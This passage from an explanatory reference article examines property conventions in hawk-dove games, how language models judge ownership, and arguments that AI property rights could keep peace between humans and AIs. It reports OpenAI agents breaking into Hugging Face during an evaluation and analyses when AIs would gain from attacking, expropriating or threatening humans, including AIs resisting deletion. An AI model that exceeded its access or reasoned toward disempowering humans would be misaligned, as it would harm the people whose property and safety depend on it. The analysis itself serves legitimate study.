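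They also conclude that possession coordinates people better than other differences do, but their results only partly support this. Groups with an earned colour, where nobody possessed anything, reached the owner-wins outcome significantly more often than groups in which the computer gave one player the tokens, so having won something beforehand seems to matter at least as much as holding the prize.

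The experiment is a weak test of Grafen's desperado effect. A slow player in the labour treatment may have been the intruder in most rounds, but a fight hurt that player as much as anyone else, and no one could lose more than a little money. The participants had also lived all their lives under property law. The authors cite studies of young children as a sign that respect for possession is partly innate, but accept that their experiment cannot separate nature from upbringing.

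Institutions probably have a lasting effect on whether people respect property. *Strangers' property* describes an experiment in rural Benin, ten years after a programme introduced formal property rights at random. Participants could take money from an anonymous person. The study found that formal rights make people respect strangers' property even when nobody enforces those rights. Some of the restraint shown by students in Rome may therefore have come from outside the laboratory.

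### Turning theft into trade

Players in hawk–dove experiments choose between only two moves under fixed rules. Kimbrough (2011), in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, gave participants more freedom by having them run a small economy in which they could specialise and exchange goods, and in which stealing cost nothing. Kimbrough first built software agents that followed simple rules of reciprocity and trial and error, and tuned them to behave as people do when property is secure. He then used the agents to predict what people would do when property was not secure.

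The agents had matched human behaviour when property was secure, but their prediction failed without that security because the participants invented a convention the agents lacked. In five of the six sessions, people developed "mutual taking", in which they traded by letting one another take goods, using the same means as theft. When Kimbrough made this convention available to the agents, they adopted it and matched human behaviour again. Six sessions are few, but the near-uniform result is striking.

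The bourgeois rule depends on a threat of injury, but the participants respected one another's property without one. They had something to gain from continued trade. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) reports a related experiment in which property sometimes emerged without outside enforcement. This happened when people formed groups, persuaded one another that everyone would benefit from avoiding theft, and showed by their actions that they meant it. Giving them ways to protect their own goods made outcomes worse on average.

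### How language models assign ownership

A convention prevents conflict only if the parties agree on who the owner is. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of people and large language models in 42 short disputes. The respondents were 108 people in China and 24 model configurations, ranging from GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, to 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. They divided 100 points among two to four claimants according to how strongly the thing belonged to each. Each model configuration answered every question five times.

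The researchers measured the similarity of two answers by the share of points they assign the same way. If one respondent splits the points 100–0 and another 70–30, their similarity is 0.7. On average, a person and a model differed by about 30 points per dispute (a similarity of 0.698), almost the same as two people (0.700). Two models differed by about 17 points (0.829).

Models also divided the points more evenly than people did. Their average evenness was equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 between two claimants, compared with 89 to 11 for people. In one dispute, a separating couple must decide who owns a tent that one of them bought. Some people gave the buyer all the points and others split them almost equally, but the models converged on 70 for the buyer.

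The amber case comes closest to the situation the bourgeois rule covers. One person digs a piece of amber out of the sand on a public beach, but a wave carries it off before he can pick it up. Someone else, who knows nothing of this, finds the amber nearby and takes it. People largely agreed, typically giving all 100 points to the finder who took the amber. The models split into two groups, one typically giving that finder 70 points and the other only 40. The group that gave 40 thus favoured the person who had seen the amber first but never held it. The New York court faced much the same question in *Pierson v. Post*, and people answered it as the court did.

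Xiao and colleagues found other gaps when they measured how far each model's answers were from the whole spread of human answers, with zero meaning a perfect match. The average distance was 0.47 for disputes about how someone first acquires a thing and 0.51 for disputes about transfers, but only 0.23 for disputes about who contributed what to a product. Some distance is unavoidable, because five similar answers from one model cannot reproduce the disagreements among 108 people. Even so, models matched people worst on first acquisition and transfer, the questions an ownership convention most needs to settle. Newer models were not always closer to people. On first acquisition, GPT-5.6 Sol was further from them than GPT-5 was.

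Models and people also reacted differently to public opinion. In disputes where the community had come to regard a later holder as the owner, models gave that holder about 16 points more than in comparable disputes without such recognition, while people gave about 4 points less. The cases differed in other details too, so recognition may not fully explain these differences.

These are judgements about other parties' disputes, so the model gains or loses nothing by its answer, whereas the bourgeois strategy concerns what a party does when it wants the property for itself. A model could identify the owner correctly and still take the property, or identify the wrong owner and still hold back out of caution. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test behaviour and that their disputes mainly concerned everyday objects. The claimants in their published examples are people, a company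 and two sports teams, and none is an AI system.

### What AI agents do

There is less evidence about conduct. An early simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), placed language-model agents with human-like drives in a world where they had to compete to survive. They began with unrestrained conflict and later made peace by submitting to an absolute ruler. This is Thomas Hobbes's solution rather than Hume's, in which people respect possession without a ruler. The models are also long out of date, and the drives the designers gave the agents may have encouraged the initial conflict.

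Other simulations, including those by Piatti and colleagues (2024) and Gupta and colleagues (2026), study how groups of agents cooperate to avoid overusing a shared resource. No agent in these simulations is an owner or an intruder. A more direct test would be to repeat the Rome experiment with AI agents, vary how much they lose from a fight, and check whether they give way to whoever already holds the prize.

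In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by the independent evaluator METR. This incident shows that AI agents sometimes enter systems that belong to someone else, but not how often they do so, or whether these agents would have stayed out if breaking in had harmed them enough, the condition on which the bourgeois rule depends.

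## Arguments that ownership rules could keep peace between humans and AIs

### Why the strong might keep the law

Since at least 2009, some economists and writers on AI have argued that people should care more about whether robots obey the law than whether they have the right values. They compare the future to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have little work to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who respect property, and they can tolerate neighbours with different opinions. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans, people could live on their savings long after robots had surpassed them.

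Robots strong enough to overturn property law would need a reason to keep it. On one view, law is a standing commitment by most of the powerful to side with whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must recruit a new majority, and each potential recruit may report the plot. A successful robbery also puts the winners at risk. Suppose 60 of 100 equally strong parties rob the other 40. Any 31 of the winners could then rob the remaining 29, and the first theft has shown that such coalitions can form. Both deterrents could work on AIs because neither depends on kindness.

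The protection fails if one party is stronger than all the others combined, because that party needs no allies. It also weakens if a clear line divides the groups. If AIs all see humans as the obvious victims, each can expect the others to join in, and none has to risk plotting. The winners also have less to fear from one another afterwards, since no equally obvious line divides them. People who make this argument therefore want humans and AIs to live under the same laws, and they prefer many kinds of AI, and mixtures of human and machine, to two distinct camps.

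### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which an AI is its maker's property and the maker may delete or retrain it at will. They consider AIs that have different goals from humans, can reason strategically, and might win or lose a conflict with them. Each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

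| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AIs with legal punishment does not help, because they already expect humans to switch them off.

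Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off is too fragile a remedy. Humans would lose by honouring it, so AIs would doubt that they will go on doing so. The right also works only for some payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for AIs. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone.

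Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans could then sell computing power to an AI in return for a new vaccine, for example. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of only 3, but the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help both sides expect trade.

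Their model ignores discounting, which lowers the value of gains that come later or may never come. They write that including it would generally just require more trades, but that holds only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000, and with any larger discount, attacking has the higher payoff. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the argument depends on both parties being patient and expecting to go on dealing with each other. An AI that expects a newer model to replace it within months may not meet those conditions.

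Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could be better than people at everything and still hire them, if its own resources were more valuable elsewhere. This depends on which resource is scarce. If computer chips are scarce, an AI gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, because people don't run on chips. But if the scarce resource is energy, which people also need, the AI does better to take it and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails once humans have nothing to offer.

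### Property without useful work

In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, Assadi argues that property could protect humans even if their labour were worthless. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI labs, so he has a professional interest in AI development continuing.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any resulting war. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next. People would work and invest less, so even those who took the property would find less to buy. He calls secure property a focal point, and argues that AIs would have the same reason to preserve it once they owned something.

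As evidence, Assadi cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. He told the podcast host Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also coming out of a world war and fighting a civil war, so these figures overstate the effect of expropriation alone. Alaskans also differ from the humans in Assadi's scenario because they produce things that other Americans want.

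Assadi would give rights only to AIs with goals that persist across situations, which he thinks current models lack. Such AIs could refuse work, demand wages and own shares or land. Companies would then recover training costs only if their AIs chose to repay them, which he thinks would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, the problem of getting AIs to want what their makers intend. Filan objected that a company able to train an AI to hand over its wages could also train it to behave safely, which would make the rights much less important. Assadi replied that later generations of AI may drift away from the values of the first, and that property could protect humans if they do.

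### Taking only from those who produce nothing

Assadi's argument requires AIs to see the robbery of humans as a threat to themselves. Filan doubted that they would. AIs could take everything from those who produce nothing and spare anyone who still does useful work, so useful AIs would have no reason to worry.

Assadi answered that a working AI will probably become obsolete while still owning what it has earned. It would then be in the humans' position, so it should not want a rule that lets others take property from those who are no longer useful. This is a good reply as long as AI progress continues and AIs care what happens to their property after they stop working. It is weaker for AIs that can be upgraded indefinitely. Assadi suggested that humans might be upgraded too, but Filan expected that to be harder than upgrading AIs, because designers can build AIs with upgrades in mind.

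The best AIs might still never fear obsolescence. But Assadi thought they would depend on weaker AIs, which might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans robbed. Filan imagined a case where the best AIs did 60% of all work and could kill the weaker ones, then run more copies of themselves on the freed computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first. He and Filan agreed that nobody yet knows how hard it will be to protect computers from such attacks.

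Filan also noted that people do not spare pigs for fear that AIs will one day treat people the same way. Assadi answered that animals take no part in any shared rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that more advanced AIs are coming. Perhaps they will, but Filan pointed out that many people who do worry about AI still eat meat.

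Race slavery is a harder case for Assadi. For generations, slaveholders in the American South took the labour and freedom of millions of people while courts protected property among white owners. The owners did not conclude that they would be enslaved next, because race marked out the victims so clearly. Assadi cites massacres during slave revolts as a reason to give AIs rights. Those revolts show the danger of oppressing a group that can fight back, but not that a dominant group must respect a weak group's property to keep its own safe.

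### Three rival rules

Assadi accepts that AIs would abandon the existing system if they gained more than they lost by switching to another focal point. He considers three alternatives.

The first is that a single superintelligent AI owns everything. Such an AI would have no equals to fear, so the argument from being next would not apply to it. Assadi thinks this could happen through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. In the model he uses, the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. An explosion requires r above 1, and he puts the chance that r has recently been that high at perhaps 50%. But recent progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, which an explosion would have to do without, so he puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%.

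If there is no intelligence explosion, Assadi expects AIs to gain power gradually. They are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so humans and AIs will work together for a time, during which it will suit AIs to use human property law. He thinks they will still be stuck with it once human labour is obsolete.

The second alternative is a rule that gives property only to those with superhuman skill at coordination. Assadi replies that even rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide information or cannot commit to keeping a promise. AIs could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it. Unequal skill also need not lead to theft. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach and does not rob him, but courts and police that Amazon does not control also protect the seller.

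AIs may also find it easier to agree than Assadi expects if many of them are copies of one model. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies with the same goals might act as a single decision-maker. Such copies would have little reason to fear one another, even without an intelligence explosion.

The third alternative is that only AIs hold property. Assadi observes that most divisions between groups never lead to war, and he expects mixed alliances of humans and AIs to be as natural as a split between the two. He thinks denying AIs rights would make that split more obvious. He concedes that total expropriation can benefit the group that carries it out. His clearest case is Tasmania, where British settlers had far better technology than the inhabitants and shared no legal system with them. He therefore expects AIs to be more dangerous if a powerful, separate AI society appears suddenly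 than if AIs gradually join human organisations.

Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the rights to improve themselves, reproduce without oversight and keep their activities private, because each could make AIs more dangerous. These limits may be sensible, but they would also put a clear distinction between humans and AIs into law, and a clear distinction makes it easier for AIs to rob humans without fearing for themselves.

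### One human owner against one strong AI

Assadi's essay and the older arguments about law do not use Maynard Smith's model. Salib and Goldstein mention the game of chicken, another name for hawk–dove, as a possible alternative to their prisoner's dilemma, but do not develop it. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply hawk–dove to humans and AI and predict a lasting mixture of aggression and cooperation. Their game has no owner or intruder, though they briefly mention respect for territory. This matters because, in the basic game, the mixture stops being stable once both sides can tell who the owner is. The following application of the bourgeois game, including its calculations, is this reference's own.

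The bourgeois rule would fail in the contest Salib and Goldstein describe, because a side gets 0 if it yields and 1,000 if it fights back. The reason is much the same as in Grafen's desperado effect, where a party that expects destruction if it yields has nothing to lose by fighting. AIs that can own nothing and expect deletion are desperados in this sense. An AI that owns nothing but values running is not a desperado if humans would let it keep running.

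Owning property would give AIs more to lose in a war. Suppose humans and AIs own all wealth between them, and the winner of a war takes whatever survives. AIs keep their current share if they stay peaceful, but if they attack, their expected share of today's wealth is their chance of winning multiplied by the fraction that survives. The table shows how much AIs would have to own already for peace to leave them with more than they could expect from war.

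| AIs' chance of winning | War destroys nothing | War destroys 20% | War destroys half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 72% | 45% |
| 99% | 99% | 79% | 50% |

The column for a war that destroys nothing gives the same threshold as the unequal-strength case. An AI that would win nine fights in ten respects a weaker owner's property only if it would lose more than nine times the value of the prize in a defeat. AIs that own more than 90% of all wealth meet that condition, because they have more than nine times as much to lose as humans have left to take. The risk of losing a modest bank account would therefore deter an AI from petty theft but not from seizing everything.

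Wealth can also buy strength. If richer AIs are more likely to win, the share they need to stay peaceful rises with the share they have. To counter this, Salib and Goldstein suggest legal limits on AIs' investment in weapons and political influence. They also suggest an emergency system that could cripple advanced chip production, which would hurt AIs more than people. In the table, this means moving to the right.

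Avoiding war would not guarantee that humans keep what they own. If AIs had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all wealth, humans could expect only 0.8% of current wealth from fighting, so they would do better to accept any settlement that left them more. AIs could take nearly everything just by threatening war. The bourgeois rule protects an owner only if the intruder expects the owner to fight, and human owners this weak could not credibly threaten to fight.

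### Many AIs and the fear of being next

In the basic game, the intruder retreats because the owner will fight. Assadi's argument does not need human owners to be strong, because an AI holds back from taking their property for fear that AIs outside the contest might later rob it.

A simple calculation shows how large a risk of losing their own property would deter AIs from robbing humans. Suppose AIs can take all of humans' property without losses of their own and divide it in proportion to what each AI already owns, and that the AIs' property was previously safe. If the robbery creates a risk that each AI later loses everything, it leaves the AIs worse off on average when that risk exceeds the humans' share of total wealth. The risk must be above 30% if humans own 30% of all wealth, but only above 1% if they own 1%. Fear of later losses would therefore protect humans more easily if they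 owned little, because each AI would gain so little by robbing them.

That chance could still be close to zero if AIs agree to take property only from humans. A property rule that covered only AIs could prevent fights among them as well as one that included humans, much as anti-bourgeois prevents fights as well as bourgeois does. Xiao and colleagues found that language models' judgements about ownership were closer to one another than to people's. If future AIs share that tendency, they may find it easier to keep a property rule among themselves after excluding humans from it.
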